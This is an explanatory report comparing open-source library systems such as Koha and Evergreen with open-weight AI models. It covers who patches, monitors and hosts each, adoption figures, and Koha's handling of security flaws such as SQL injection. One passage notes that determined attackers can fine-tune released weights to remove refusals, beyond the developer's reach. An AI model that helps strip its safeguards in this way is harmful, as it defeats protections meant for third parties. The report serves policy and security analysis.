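# Open-source library systems and open-weight AI models: who maintains safety, and who holds power, when the vendor no longer runs the software

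## What is being compared?

An integrated library system (ILS) is the software a library uses for its catalogue, loans, patron records and purchasing. Most libraries license one from a company, but since 2000 many have switched to open-source systems, whose source code anyone may read, change, run and share under its licence. The best known are Koha, which began in New Zealand, and Evergreen, which began in the US state of Georgia. Organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) now have a similar choice. They can buy online access to the strongest models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, or they can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without involving the company that trained them.

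A vendor, meaning a company that sells a proprietary system or access to a closed model, controls the updates to its product. When an organisation adopts open software instead, nobody automatically takes on that role. This raises the questions of who fixes flaws, watches for trouble and prevents misuse, and whether the organisation gains bargaining power over its suppliers. Libraries have faced both questions for a quarter of a century, and users of open-weight models have faced them for only a few years.

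Open-source integrated library systems (ILS) are still a minority choice among US libraries. About 10% of academic libraries and 17% of public libraries used one in 2023, according to an annual industry report excerpted by the library news site infoDOCKET.

### What a library system does and holds

Evergreen's functions are fairly typical of a library system. Marshall Breeding, who has long compiled the main annual survey of library software, describes them in his chapter *Evergreen* (2017). The software has modules for circulation (loans, renewals and overdue notices), cataloguing, ordering and paying for new stock, print periodicals, and the online catalogue that the public searches.

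The system also holds a lot of information about patrons. Evergreen sorts them into categories, each with its own loan rules, and can link the accounts of family members. When Georgia's libraries moved to the system, Library Journal's *Evergreen* reported that staff had to transfer patron details, unpaid bills, current loans and reservations as well as the catalogue. An intruder could find out who has borrowed what and who owes money.

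*The Commercial Angle* (Breeding, 2008) put the typical life of an ILS at 10 to 15 years, so whoever takes on the upkeep does so for that long.

### What model weights are

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training sets their values, and a comparatively short program combines them with a user's text to compute a reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from August 2025, has roughly 120 billion weights. Anyone with a model's file and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

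A customer of a closed model normally never receives the weights file. The customer's software sends each request over the internet to the vendor's machines, through an API (application programming interface), and they send back the reply. The vendor can therefore update safety filters, monitor how people use the model, revoke a customer's access or shut the system down. A developer that has published its weights can do none of this to the copies other people hold. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) draws this contrast to explain why decisions before release matter so much.

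Repairs face the same difficulty. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by international experts, states that nobody can roll back every copy of a downloaded model or ensure that every copy receives a safety update. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the safety document for the two models, acknowledges that determined attackers could fine-tune them (train them further, changing the weights) to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or withdraw access.

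The term "open source" fits these models badly, though people often use it. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download, and notes that most such releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline.

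That omission weakens the comparison with library systems. A library that downloads Koha gets the same code that Koha's own programmers edit, so a competent programmer can find and rewrite the part that sends overdue notices. A company that downloads gpt-oss gets the trained model without the original materials needed to rebuild it. The company can adjust the model by fine-tuning, but nobody can read its 120 billion numbers the way a programmer reads code.

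### Where Koha and Evergreen came from

In 1999 the Horowhenua Library Trust ran the public libraries of a district of about 30,000 people north of Wellington. Its ILS was 12 years old and ran on a server with a 386 processor, a chip from the mid-1980s. Joann Ransom and Rosalie Blake, who worked for the trust, and Chris Cormack, the lead programmer, describe what happened in *How Hard Can It Be?* (2009). They expected the old system to keep working when the date changed to 2000 but were sure their network would not. The trust asked suppliers for proposals and found no product that suited it. Some systems did more than it needed and cost more than it could pay. The affordable ones met only some of its needs, and every one required costlier telecommunications than what the trust already had.

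With barely 15 weeks to go, the trust commissioned a new system from Katipo Communications, a Wellington web firm it already knew well. Katipo proposed a web-based system that could run over an ordinary telephone line with a dial-up modem. The system, named Koha after the Māori word for a gift or contribution, went live on 5 January 2000. The programming cost about 40% of the price of an average ready-made system, and there was no annual licence fee.

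Katipo also suggested the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who passes on a modified version to make its source code available too. Part of the motive was that the firm's staff did not necessarily want to support a proprietary system for the rest of their days, so open source was from the beginning partly a way for the developer to share the maintenance.

The trust's customised copy of Koha worked so well that the trust stopped upgrading. Meanwhile, programmers elsewhere rebuilt Koha to handle MARC, the standard format for catalogue records, which left the trust on a fork, a separately developed copy that it had to maintain alone. When the trust upgraded in 2005, after five years without upgrading, its staff lost features they had relied on, and Ransom and colleagues write that they had only themselves to blame.

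Evergreen came from a much larger organisation, the Georgia Public Library Service. This state agency runs PINES, a shared catalogue and lending network. In 2004 PINES connected 252 public libraries and had about 8 million items and 1.6 million registered borrowers. It used Unicorn, a proprietary ILS from Sirsi Corporation (now SirsiDynix). PINES staff wanted a system that let each library keep its own policies within one statewide database, and they were not convinced that any commercial product could do this at their scale. In June 2004 the state librarian announced that the agency would write its own system. PINES switched to Evergreen over Labor Day weekend in 2006, and its libraries opened with it on 5 September.

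The savings were large. Library Journal reported a quote of nearly $2 million for upgrading to a newer commercial system, plus $1.5 million for a server. The machines for Evergreen cost about $250,000, though PINES also added two staff members and paid for some outside help. The magazine also interviewed Breeding, who thought open-source projects were riskier than commercial products for a library's critical functions.

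Less than a year after the launch, PINES was again paying an outside firm to help look after its ILS. Many of the original developers had left the state payroll to found a company, Equinox Software, in February 2007, and by July PINES had a support contract with it.

### Licence and hosting are separate choices

In that period, a library that licensed a proprietary ILS usually installed it on a server in its own building or in the data centre of its university or local government, so for most libraries, moving to open source did not mean leaving the vendor's machines. Smart Libraries Newsletter's *Pros and Cons of SaaS solutions* (2017) calls this kind of local installation "the dominant way until recent years". Neither of the two founding organisations was leaving a vendor's data centre. Horowhenua's old system ran on the trust's ageing 386 server. PINES paid its vendor $200,000 a year for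 support and a separate company another $200,000 to house the server. It then put the Evergreen machines in a commercial data centre as well, at less than half the cost.

Open-source licences changed who could write fixes for the ILS. Before open source, the vendor wrote them, while the library maintained and secured the server. The library still did the server work under open source, but anyone could write fixes, including its own programmers, a hired firm or volunteers in another country. Vendor hosting became widespread later, and companies now host both open and proprietary systems.

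Tse and colleagues note that vendors typically provide closed AI models through controlled channels such as APIs. A company that swaps one for an open-weight model on its own servers therefore changes the licence and the host at once. It has to learn to run the machines just as it loses the vendor's protections, whereas many libraries that adopted Koha or Evergreen had already run servers for years.

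Self-hosting means running software or a model on machines that the deployer (the organisation putting it to use) owns or rents and administers itself. What counts is who does the administering. A library that installs Koha on rented Amazon servers and looks after it there is self-hosting. A hosting company is a firm or non-profit that does this work for others, usually for a fee. Licence and hosting together give four combinations:

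| | Vendor or hosting company runs it | Deployer runs it |
|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | Library: Alma<br>AI: a closed model through OpenAI's API | Library: Library.Solution on a library's own server<br>AI: Google's Gemini in a customer's data centre |
| **Open** | Library: Koha on a support company's servers<br>AI: GLM-5.3 through an API | Library: Evergreen at PINES<br>AI: gpt-oss on a company's own servers |

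Clarivate, a publicly traded company, sells Alma mainly to academic and national libraries. Alma had 2,835 installations, according to Library Technology Guides' *Library Systems Report 2026*. It is a library services platform, a newer class of product for which local hosting may not be available. Library.Solution is an older kind of system for mid-sized public libraries and school districts. Its vendor has been trying to move customers to its own cloud service, but only 49.4% use it, so about half still run the software locally.

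The AI counterpart to Library.Solution is Google Cloud's offer to run its proprietary Gemini models on equipment inside a customer's own data centre. DataCentreNews UK describes two versions. One has no connection to the internet, and Google says it cannot shut that version down remotely. The other stays connected, and Google manages its software updates, so it falls between the two columns of the table. The disconnected version shows that a vendor can give up remote control of a model without opening the weights.

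Among the open combinations, PINES has relied mainly on its own technical staff since 2012 and buys consulting when it needs it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* names AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake as early partners, whose uses ranged from hosting the models on their own premises to fine-tuning them on specialised data. OpenAI does not serve these models through ChatGPT or its own API, so anyone who wants to use them must run them or find a host.

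Many libraries that choose open-source software still have another organization run it. ByWater Solutions, an American company, has 1,710 Koha customers, and Breeding's chapter *Koha* (2017) describes hosting on the support company's servers as the most common arrangement for libraries that use such companies. Similarly, customers could use Z.AI's AI model GLM-5.3 through an API before its full weights came out, and anyone who still uses it that way depends on the host's machines even though the weights are public.

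Some products combine open-source and proprietary software. The American company EBSCO sells hosting for FOLIO, an open-source system for academic libraries, in a package that also contains proprietary components. Equinox built a proprietary platform, Sequoia, to host Evergreen. A library using either service could move the open-source software to another host but would lose the proprietary parts.

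### Safety maintenance and leverage

Safety maintenance is the continuing work of patching flaws, monitoring use and preventing misuse. Patching means changing software to close a flaw and installing the change on the machines that need it. In a library, this covers the ILS and the operating system and database it runs on. With an open-weight model, engineers can patch the surrounding software as usual, but changing the model's behaviour means changing or replacing the weights. Either kind of fix reaches users only if they install it. Tse and colleagues contrast this with a hosted proprietary model, where the host can roll out a fix to everyone at once.

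Monitoring means watching a running system for signs of attack, failure or abuse. The host is usually best placed to do it. ByWater, for instance, strengthened its infrastructure after attacks on its customers' public catalogues. A deployer that hosts its own system has to monitor it.

Misuse control covers the measures that stop people from using a system to do harm. A library can restrict which staff may open patron records. An AI developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and a vendor or deployer can place filters around it. Both of these AI measures are called safeguards. OpenAI warns that organisations using gpt-oss will in some contexts have to add their own safeguards to match those built into its hosted products. Misuse of an ILS mostly hurts the library and its patrons, while someone with a capable AI model can harm people who have no connection to the deployer. Libraries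 are therefore likely to offer better evidence on patching than on misuse.

A deployer can pay someone else to do much of this work. Breeding noted in 2008 that libraries that paid a hosting fee typically no longer had to handle backups, server administration and security patches themselves, whether their integrated library system was open source or proprietary.

Leverage is a customer's power to get better terms by credibly threatening to leave. The threat is credible only if leaving would be less burdensome than accepting the current terms. A library that leaves a proprietary ILS vendor must also give up the software, so it has to extract and convert its data, configure a new system and retrain almost all its staff. Open source should make leaving easier, because the library can change support companies and keep its ILS. Breeding added "at least in theory", and in 2008 he knew of no major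 case of a library doing so. A dispute over LibLime, then the leading Koha company in the United States, soon tested the theory.

Deployers of open-weight models have a similar exit. They can move the same weights to another host or onto their own machines, and the developer cannot take the copies back. But most deployers will still depend on a company that can afford to train the next, better model.

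## Do organisations that choose open software or open models run them themselves?

In rich countries, most libraries that choose an open-source system pay a company to support it. Breeding's chapter *Koha* counts 997 American libraries that used Koha in 2017. Of these, 80, or about 8%, had no support company. ByWater Solutions supported 667, and LibLime, which PTFS had bought, supported 223. Breeding adds that the great majority of Koha libraries in the United Kingdom and most of Europe also paid for support.

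Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for open-weight models. Their use is growing quickly, but the best-known figures come from companies that host models or pass requests on to hosts, so those figures mostly measure use on somebody else's machines.

### Libraries that pay for help and libraries that go it alone

A library that runs Koha on its own needs a server and people to install the software, test it, document it and train the staff. The 80 American libraries that did so in 2017 were not especially large, averaging 1.6 buildings each, the same as ByWater's customers. Technical staff probably mattered more than size, though buildings are a crude measure of size.

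Many libraries have no such staff. An academic librarian wrote in a comment published by Library Technology Guides that a small staff "would need support to be able to use open source". Breeding thinks a library can use open-source software without having its own experts. If a company provides full hosting and support, the library usually needs no more technical skill than it would for a proprietary system.

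Some libraries pay a company to install and maintain Koha on a server in the library's own building, although hosting is more common. By 2017 very few libraries new to Koha put it on local machines, and Breeding notes that the same was true of proprietary systems.

Some libraries hire a company for the difficult first installation and later take over the work themselves, which the licence allows.

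Libraries in poorer countries more often run Koha alone. Many can afford neither a proprietary licence nor a support contract, but they can develop the technical skills. Some share the work of local customisation. Nobody knows how many libraries run Koha alone. The directory libraries.org listed 4,705 Koha libraries worldwide in 2017, but Breeding thought the true number might exceed 10,000, because open-source installations are hard to track and the directory covers many countries poorly. If that estimate is right, more than half were missing from the directory. Libraries without a support company were probably the easiest to miss, so the worldwide share that runs Koha alone could be far above the American 8%.

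Libraries can also share one installation. In 2017 the Northeast Kansas Library System ran a single Koha installation for 53 members, and the Central Kansas Library System ran another for 42. PINES does the same in Georgia with Evergreen, so a small-town library there can use open-source software without administering it or relying on a commercial host to do so.

### The open-source share of American libraries

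American Libraries' *2023 Library Systems Report* estimated that about 10% of US academic libraries and 17% of public libraries used open-source systems, but that estimate is now more than three years old.

The share had grown since 2017, when Breeding's *The Impact of Open Source Library Resource Management Systems* found Koha or Evergreen in 1,217 of 9,493 public libraries (12.8%) and 163 of 3,045 academic libraries (5.4%). The academic share nearly doubled over the next six years. Part of that increase probably came from FOLIO, which was still in development in 2017.

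Proprietary products still dominated in 2026, according to Library Technology Guides. Its report for that year lists 384 libraries using FOLIO with support from EBSCO or Index Data, a smaller software company that helped build FOLIO. Alma, the leading proprietary competitor, had more than seven times as many. In 2025 the two FOLIO companies together signed 48 new contracts, while Alma gained 85.

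### How a few dozen people support thousands of libraries

The companies that support open-source library systems are small. The 2026 report from Library Technology Guides gives both their customer numbers and their staff, from which it is possible to work out a rough ratio:

| Company | Customers for its main open-source system | Staff | Customers per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByWater Solutions | 1,710 (Koha) | 52 | 33 |
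| Equinox | 934 (Evergreen) | 17 | 55 |
| Index Data | 41 (FOLIO) | 24 | 1.7 |
| EBSCO | 343 (FOLIO) | 2,788 | 0.1 |

EBSCO's ratio means very little, because most of its 2,788 employees work on its other businesses, such as research databases and journal subscriptions. The other ratios are also rough. ByWater's staff also support Aspen Discovery, an open-source public catalogue, in 792 libraries. Equinox supports 279 Aspen customers and 49 Koha customers besides its Evergreen work, and many of its 934 libraries share an installation, so its staff look after far fewer than 934 systems. Index Data develops software for other organisations, and FOLIO sites tend to be large academic or national libraries that need more attention.

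Even so, if an employee works about 220 days a year, each ByWater customer gets the equivalent of roughly seven days of one person's time, including sales and administrative staff. A library could not hire its own Koha specialist for seven days a year and expect that person to be available whenever the catalogue failed.

The arrangement works because much of the labour is the same for every customer. An engineer who has tested a new version on one Koha server can install it on hundreds of similar ones with little extra effort. When attackers hit the public catalogues of several customers, the company can find a defence once and apply it for all of them. A support team can also cover holidays and resignations, which is difficult for a library with a single systems librarian.

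Open-source companies save on programming as well. ByWater has 11 developers for its 1,710 Koha customers, because it shares the development of Koha with other companies, libraries and volunteers. The Library Corporation, which sells the proprietary systems Library.Solution and Carl.Solution, has 49 developers for 448 customers, and its total staff of 123 means it has fewer than four customers per employee.

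The licence does not explain the whole difference. Book Systems, another proprietary vendor, has 57 employees serving 5,477 libraries, or 96 libraries each, a much higher ratio than ByWater's. Many of its customers are schools and small public libraries, which need less individual help. Customers' size and needs seem to matter at least as much as whether the code is open.

Pooling also leaves many libraries dependent on a few people. LibLime had 28 employees at the end of 2008. When PTFS bought it in January 2010, 11 remained, and Breeding reports that they were responsible for 108 support agreements covering about 500 library buildings. The libraries kept their legal right to run Koha throughout, but they relied on LibLime for day-to-day help.

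The companies that followed have been steadier. ByWater grew from 4 employees in 2009 to 30 in 2020 and 52 in 2025, while Equinox shrank slightly, from 20 in 2020 to 17. They still depend on particular individuals. In late 2024 Mark Noble, the principal developer of Aspen Discovery, left ByWater and co-founded a company to develop and support the software. A library that runs its own system is at greater risk from such departures, because it may have only one expert.

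### Four ways to run an open-weight model

A company that wants to use an open-weight model has a similar range of choices. It can run the model on its own hardware or on machines rented from a cloud company. It can use a managed service, in which a cloud platform installs and operates the model and the customer only sends requests. Or it can buy access from an inference company, which specialises in running trained models for others.

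Hardware costs make hosting more attractive for AI models than for library systems. Open-weight models range from less than 1 billion to nearly 3 trillion parameters, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). At one byte per parameter, the smallest need less than a gigabyte of memory, which an ordinary phone can spare. The largest need almost 3 terabytes, spread across many specialised chips called GPUs. GPUs cost the same whether they are busy or idle, so a company with occasional requests saves money by sharing them with other customers.

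Heavy use can strengthen the case for an organisation to run a model itself, because it keeps the hardware busy. The telecoms company AT&T uses an average of 45 billion tokens a day, or more than 500,000 a second, according to Dow Jones' *Why AT&T is Betting Big on Open-Weight AI*. Tokens are the fragments of words that AI companies use to measure and price text.

Each arrangement gives different people control over the model. The table sets out who has the technical means to act, with a closed model for comparison:

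| Arrangement | Who updates or replaces the model | Who can record requests | Who can filter requests and replies | Who can switch the service off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model through the vendor's API | Vendor | Vendor and deployer | Vendor and deployer | Vendor |
| Open-weight model on the deployer's own hardware | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Open-weight model on rented machines | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer, or the cloud company by withdrawing the machines |
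| Open-weight model on a cloud platform's managed service | Platform, though the deployer chooses among the versions on offer | Platform and deployer | Platform and deployer | Platform |
| Open-weight model through an inference company | Inference company, though the deployer chooses among the versions on offer | Inference company and deployer | Inference company and deployer | Inference company |

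A deployer can always record and filter what passes through its own software, even when another company runs the model, and it can stop using any service. The rows differ in whether anyone else has those powers. A host that operates the model can normally keep records of its customers' requests, though a contract or a privacy law may forbid it. A cloud company that only rents out machines controls the hardware but does not usually handle the requests that its customers' programs process.

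Managed services and inference companies give the deployer almost the same control. In practice, they often differ in convenience. A business that already keeps its data on a cloud platform can use a model there under an existing contract, while using an inference company usually means assessing another supplier.

The developer that trained the model appears in the four open-weight rows only if it also hosts the model, as some developers do. For as long as customers use GLM-5.3 through Z.AI's own API, for example, Z.AI has much the same control over them as OpenAI has over users of its closed models.

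Sometimes another company stands between the deployer and the company that runs the model. OpenRouter, for example, sells access to many models through a single API and passes each request to a company that runs the chosen model. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that the number of such companies on its platform rose from 78 to 131 in a year. Several often compete to run the same model. If a deployer lets OpenRouter choose among them, its requests may pass through two outside companies, and the second may change from one request to the next.

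Libraries rarely face anything so complicated. A library that pays ByWater to host Koha knows which company holds its patron records and whom to call when the system fails.

### What the adoption figures measure

Much of the evidence on open-weight adoption comes from gateways, services that let a company reach many AI models through one connection. Databricks, which sells data and AI software, runs one called Unity Gateway. The company's AI Index draws on anonymised data from more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (Blake, 2026) reports that the open-weight share of tokens in the index rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in November.

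That is a large increase for four months, but all of it is in hosted use. Databricks explains in a note to the index that this comparison covers only models it hosts itself. A bank that runs DeepSeek on its own servers, or buys it from another host, adds nothing to the 30.9%. The increase therefore does not show that companies are running their own models.

Databricks also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the hosting that it measures. In November it published an article arguing for the use of open-weight models on its platform. This commercial interest is no reason to doubt the count, but Databricks' customers may not be typical businesses.

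The shift went further on OpenRouter, where open-weight models handled 31% of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. These models also ran on machines belonging to inference companies or developers, so the figures exclude self-hosting. OpenRouter acknowledges that it is not the whole market. Among its American users, open models accounted for 58% of use in August 2026, up from 10% a year earlier (Tan, 2026, *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*).

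Gillin reports that the open-weight share of traffic on a third gateway, run by the web-hosting company Vercel, grew from 7% in December 2025 to 56% in August 2026. All three companies recorded a steep rise, and their different customers probably explain much of the gap between 30.9% and 78%.

Counting tokens exaggerates how far businesses have switched. AI agents, programs that call a model repeatedly to complete a task, resend the same instructions and files at every step. In October 2026 the average agent request on OpenRouter contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. Agents made only 21% of requests in November but accounted for 79% of tokens, so a few companies that use agents heavily can change the total substantially. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money customers spent on OpenRouter.

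The share of businesses involved looks smaller still. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks its customers' spending on AI. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that spent money on AI in July 2026 paid for a model-serving platform, up from 4.5% in January. These platforms let businesses use open-weight models without running them themselves. Ramp's figure misses companies that run the weights on hardware they already own, because they don't pay a platform.

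Less formal surveys gave similar results. In August 2026 the research firm Gartner estimated that open models supported less than 10% of business use cases, though it expected them to support more than half within two years, Dow Jones reported. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), published the same month, described open models as far from the norm in large organisations but more popular in heavily regulated industries. Scott Likens, the chief AI engineer at the consulting firm PwC, told Kulp that clients were very interested but were experimenting with the models rather than using them at scale.

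These estimates can all be right, because a few heavy users can generate most of the tokens on a gateway while the typical business is still running a trial. By November some of the summer's trials had probably become regular use, so the August estimates may already be too low.

None of the figures separates models that companies run themselves from models that a host runs for them. A self-hosting company has no reason to report its traffic to anyone, just as a library can install Koha without telling libraries.org. The gateway figures show that hosted use of open weights is large and growing, but not whether it is growing faster than self-hosting.

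Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* predicts that businesses will adopt open-weight models faster than they learn to host them, because an inference company can supply the GPUs, keep the service reliable and add capacity when demand rises. The experience of Koha libraries and the cost of AI hardware both support this forecast, although companies can start hosting more easily with small models that run on a laptop than with the largest ones.

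### Companies that run their own models

AT&T is the best-documented large user of open models, but even its figures do not show how much it hosts itself. Andy Markus, the company's chief data and AI officer, told Tan that open models accounted for 20% of its AI use by May 2026 and later 40%. On 12 August, between those two points, he had told Dow Jones the share was about 25%. Either use rose very quickly in late summer or the company was not always counting the same thing.

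The Financial Times repeated the 40% figure on 27 September and added that AT&T planned to reach 70% within a year, according to a Korean summary by 이 (2026), *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. All of these figures measure how much of AT&T's AI work uses open models, wherever the models run. The company can run them in its own data centres, and Markus expects it to combine models on its own hardware with others in the cloud. How the 40% divides between the two is not public.

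AT&T's use of the models is clearer. It built a router that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. It uses only open models to summarise and analyse transcripts of customer service calls. It also customised an open model called OTel with telecoms data, so that AI agents can trace the causes of network faults. AT&T does so much of its own engineering that it is more like PINES than like the typical Koha library.

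Digital Realty, which owns and operates data centres, is a clearer case of self-hosting. It has built an internal chat system on open-weight models, according to *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心. The company chooses between open and commercial models according to how sensitive a task is. It sends some internal data only to models on its private infrastructure, and it sends no customer data to outside frontier models.

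Confidentiality is a reason to self-host, because a managed service protects it only in part. A company that moves from a closed model to an open one on a cloud platform keeps its data away from the closed model's vendor, but the platform now handles that data. To keep its requests from every company that operates models for others, it must run the model itself, on machines it owns or rents. Markus also named control over company data as a reason AT&T prefers open models.

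Both companies started with advantages. AT&T has data centres, engineers and an enormous volume of requests, and Digital Realty's business is running data centres. A medium-sized firm without these advantages would have to hire people to operate the model before it gained the same control.

Even a company that runs everything itself usually gets the weights from someone else's website. Hugging Face, the main library of downloadable models, hosts more than 3 million. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia confirmed it was buying Hugging Face for $12.9 billion. Zeus Kerravala, an analyst whom Gillin quotes, says most businesses find, adapt and deploy open-weight models through that site. The site's owner can decide which models and new versions it continues to offer.

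## Who fixes security flaws in an open-source library system?

A few dozen developers write and check Koha's security fixes, and many of them work for companies that sell Koha support. The same fixes work for every library that uses the software, but each library, or the company that hosts its system, has to install them. The developers publish their discussions once a fix is out, so their work is much easier to observe than the installation.

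### From a private report to a public fix

Anyone who finds a flaw can file a "Koha security" bug in the project's online tracker. Koha Community's *Report a Security Bug* explains that only the reporter and a security group can see it. The group's core members are the release manager for the newest version, the maintainers of older supported versions, and the quality assurance (QA) team.

David Cook, a developer at the Australian company Prosentient Systems, described the next steps in *Initial draft of SECURITY.md* (2025). A member of the group reproduces the flaw, rates its severity and often writes a patch. A second person tests the patch and a third does a QA check. The release manager and maintainers then add it to every supported version for the next monthly release. The bug report becomes public after that release.

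Bug 41593 went through all these steps in January 2026. A researcher using the name shukrulloh70 reported it in *Authenticated SQL Injection in staff side suggestions* (2026). The flaw was in the page where staff manage patrons' purchase suggestions. Koha copied part of the page's web address straight into a database command, so a staff member with few privileges could add commands of their own, an attack known as SQL injection. The researcher used it to extract a password hash, the scrambled form in which Koha stores a password. Cook pointed out that the hash appeared only in the server's error logs, not on the attacker's screen, but agreed that a patient attacker could still extract data by other means.

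| Date (2026) | Step | Who did it |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Reported the flaw | shukrulloh70 |
| 11 January | Wrote a patch | David Cook, Prosentient Systems |
| 12 January | Tested the patch and wrote an automated test | Jonathan Druart, Koha developer |
| 16 January | Did the QA check | Lisette Scheer, ByWater Solutions |
| 20 January | Adapted the patch to version 24.11 | Jonathan Druart |
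| 22 January | Added it to version 22.11 | Wainui Witika-Park, Catalyst |
| 28–30 January | Published the fixed releases | Release manager Lucas Gass of ByWater and the version maintainers |
| 29 January | Made the bug report public | Lucas Gass |
| 11 March | Published a CVE | TuranSec |
| From late January | Installed the fix | Each library or its hosting company |

Cook uploaded the first patch less than two and a half hours after the report. The next two weeks or so were spent checking the patch, adapting it to older versions and waiting for the monthly release, which was delayed from its planned date of 26 January.

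Companies pay for much of the work on Koha, though its website asks people who report security flaws to give "the volunteers that work on the project" enough time. *Koha 25.11.01 released* (Koha Community, 2026), the notes for one of the fixed releases, credits companies with 32 of 53 patches. ByWater supplied 13 and the British firm Open Fifth 8. ByWater bought a stake in Open Fifth in 2023, according to Library Technology Guides. Libraries also contribute, and Athens County Public Libraries in Ohio wrote 10 of the patches. A library that runs Koha without a support company gets these patches free but still depends on those companies staying in business.

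### Secrecy and the six-week gap

The researcher first filed bug 41593 as an ordinary bug, so shukrulloh70's notice, *Authenticated SQL Injection in Koha staff interface allows full database compromise*, went to a public mailing list and named the vulnerable page. Anyone reading the list that day could have started looking for a way to exploit the flaw more than two weeks before a fix was released.

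The researcher also asked several times about getting a CVE, a public identifier for a known security flaw. Cook and Gass asked for patience, so that libraries could install the fix as soon as they heard about the flaw. TuranSec, an organisation that assigns these identifiers, submitted CVE-2026-31844 to the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) on 11 March, six weeks after the fix came out. A library that followed Koha's own announcements could have patched in January, but one relying on software that checks for CVEs would not have had a warning until March.

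Even then, libraries on old versions may have had no warning. The NVD entry lists affected versions only from 24.11.0, although Cook had told the researcher that lower versions were affected too, and Witika-Park had needed to fix 22.11. A scanner that relies on the NVD's range would not flag an unpatched copy of 22.11.

The delay was shorter in a later case. On 4 August, Koha fixed a flaw in its tool for printing patron cards, and TuranSec published the CVE a week later, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72608* (2026).

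### Supported and unsupported versions

Koha's developers publish a major version every May and November and number it by year and month, so 25.11 came out in November 2025. Each version gets roughly monthly updates for a limited period. Koha Community's newsletter for August 2026 lists 26.05, 25.11, 25.05 and 24.11 as supported. Version 24.11 has long-term support, for libraries that prefer to upgrade less often. All four received three security fixes on 26 August.

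The Koha community eventually stops supplying fixes for each version, though the software keeps working on a library's server. For example, version 22.11, an earlier long-term release, was still getting updates in February 2026, according to that month's Koha Community newsletter, but was no longer listed in the July newsletter.

Once the supported versions have a fix, the bug report becomes public, and it may include instructions for carrying out the attack, as the report on bug 41593 does. This timing protects libraries that keep up to date, but it leaves those that don't, including any on unsupported versions, more exposed than before the flaw came to light.

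A library in this position can upgrade, adapt the patch to its old version, or pay someone to adapt it. Adapting a patch is sometimes easy. Druart's patch for 24.11 also worked on 22.11, which was two years older. Adapting gets harder as the versions diverge, and the library has to do it again for every new flaw. Customers of a proprietary vendor do not have the option of adapting a patch.

Installing a fix on a supported version takes little effort. In 2021, after someone reported a critical flaw that let users of the public catalogue gain extra privileges, the developers prepared fixes for four versions in about a week without waiting for the monthly release. The announcement, *Security releases for all stable branches* (Druart, 2021), opened with "Don't ignore this email!" and gave the two commands that would install the fix on most servers. The difficulty for a self-hosting library is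 having someone who reads the email and has time to act on it.

### What hosting companies install

Most American Koha libraries pay for hosting and leave installing updates to the hosting company. ByWater moves its customers to a new major version every April and October, according to ByWater Solutions' *ByWater Upgrade Cycle*. It waits several months after each version is released and tries it first on test servers and at a few volunteer libraries. Most customers received version 25.11 between 20 and 23 April 2026, according to ByWater Solutions' *ByWater Koha 25.11 Upgrade Hub*.

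This caution can delay security fixes. In late August, ByWater Solutions' *25.11 Bug Roundup* announced that customers would get no point updates beyond 25.11.06 before the October upgrade. By then the community had released 25.11.07, which fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code on a library's server. Version 25.11.08 followed with three more security fixes.

These dates do not prove that ByWater left its customers exposed. The company builds its own Koha packages and often adds single fixes between updates, and several of its employees belong to the group that sees security reports early. It could easily have installed the security patches separately, but the company did not say in its notice whether it had, so a customer would have to ask.

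### A flaw that lasted almost 18 years

CVE-2026-6428 was another SQL injection flaw, in a report that lists items nobody has borrowed. A staff member with permission to run reports could use it to read the whole database, including patrons' personal details, loan records and password hashes. The flaw is a difficult case for the argument, often made by supporters of open source, that publishing code makes it safer because more people can look for mistakes.

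GCVE's *Koha SQL Injection in reports/catalogue_out.pl via Filter URL Parameter* (2026) traces the faulty code to a change made on 9 July 2008. In 2015 developers fixed the same kind of flaw in neighbouring files but missed this one. Sanjar Tulkinov, a security researcher, found it, and the fix appeared in Koha Community's *Koha 25.11.05 released* (2026) on 28 May. Anyone could have read the file for nearly 18 years, but the 2015 oversight is more damaging because the developers already knew what kind of mistake to look for.

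Because the code was open, Tulkinov could identify the faulty lines and then help repair them. Koha Community's *Koha 26.05.02 released* (2026) credits the researcher with three patches and testing 11 others. Across three releases in July and August, developers fixed SQL injection flaws in six more report files. The August notes also mention a repair to the unborrowed-items report, which had stopped working properly, possibly as a side effect of the security fix. Such side effects are one reason hosting companies like to test updates before installing them.

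Proprietary systems may have as many old flaws as open-source ones, or more. Outsiders cannot read a vendor's code or find out when a mistake entered it, so they cannot calculate how long its flaws last. A proprietary system may have few published CVEs only because fewer people could inspect its code.

### The security releases of 2026

The number of security fixes rose sharply during the year. Koha 25.11.01 had two in January, and the February update had one. Koha Community's *Koha 24.11.14 released* (2026) lists two in March, and 25.11.05 had another two in May. Koha Community's *Koha 26.05.01 released* (2026) lists five at the start of July. Version 26.05.02 had eight on 4 August, and three more followed later that month. The August count omits several SQL injection fixes that developers listed under ordinary bugs.

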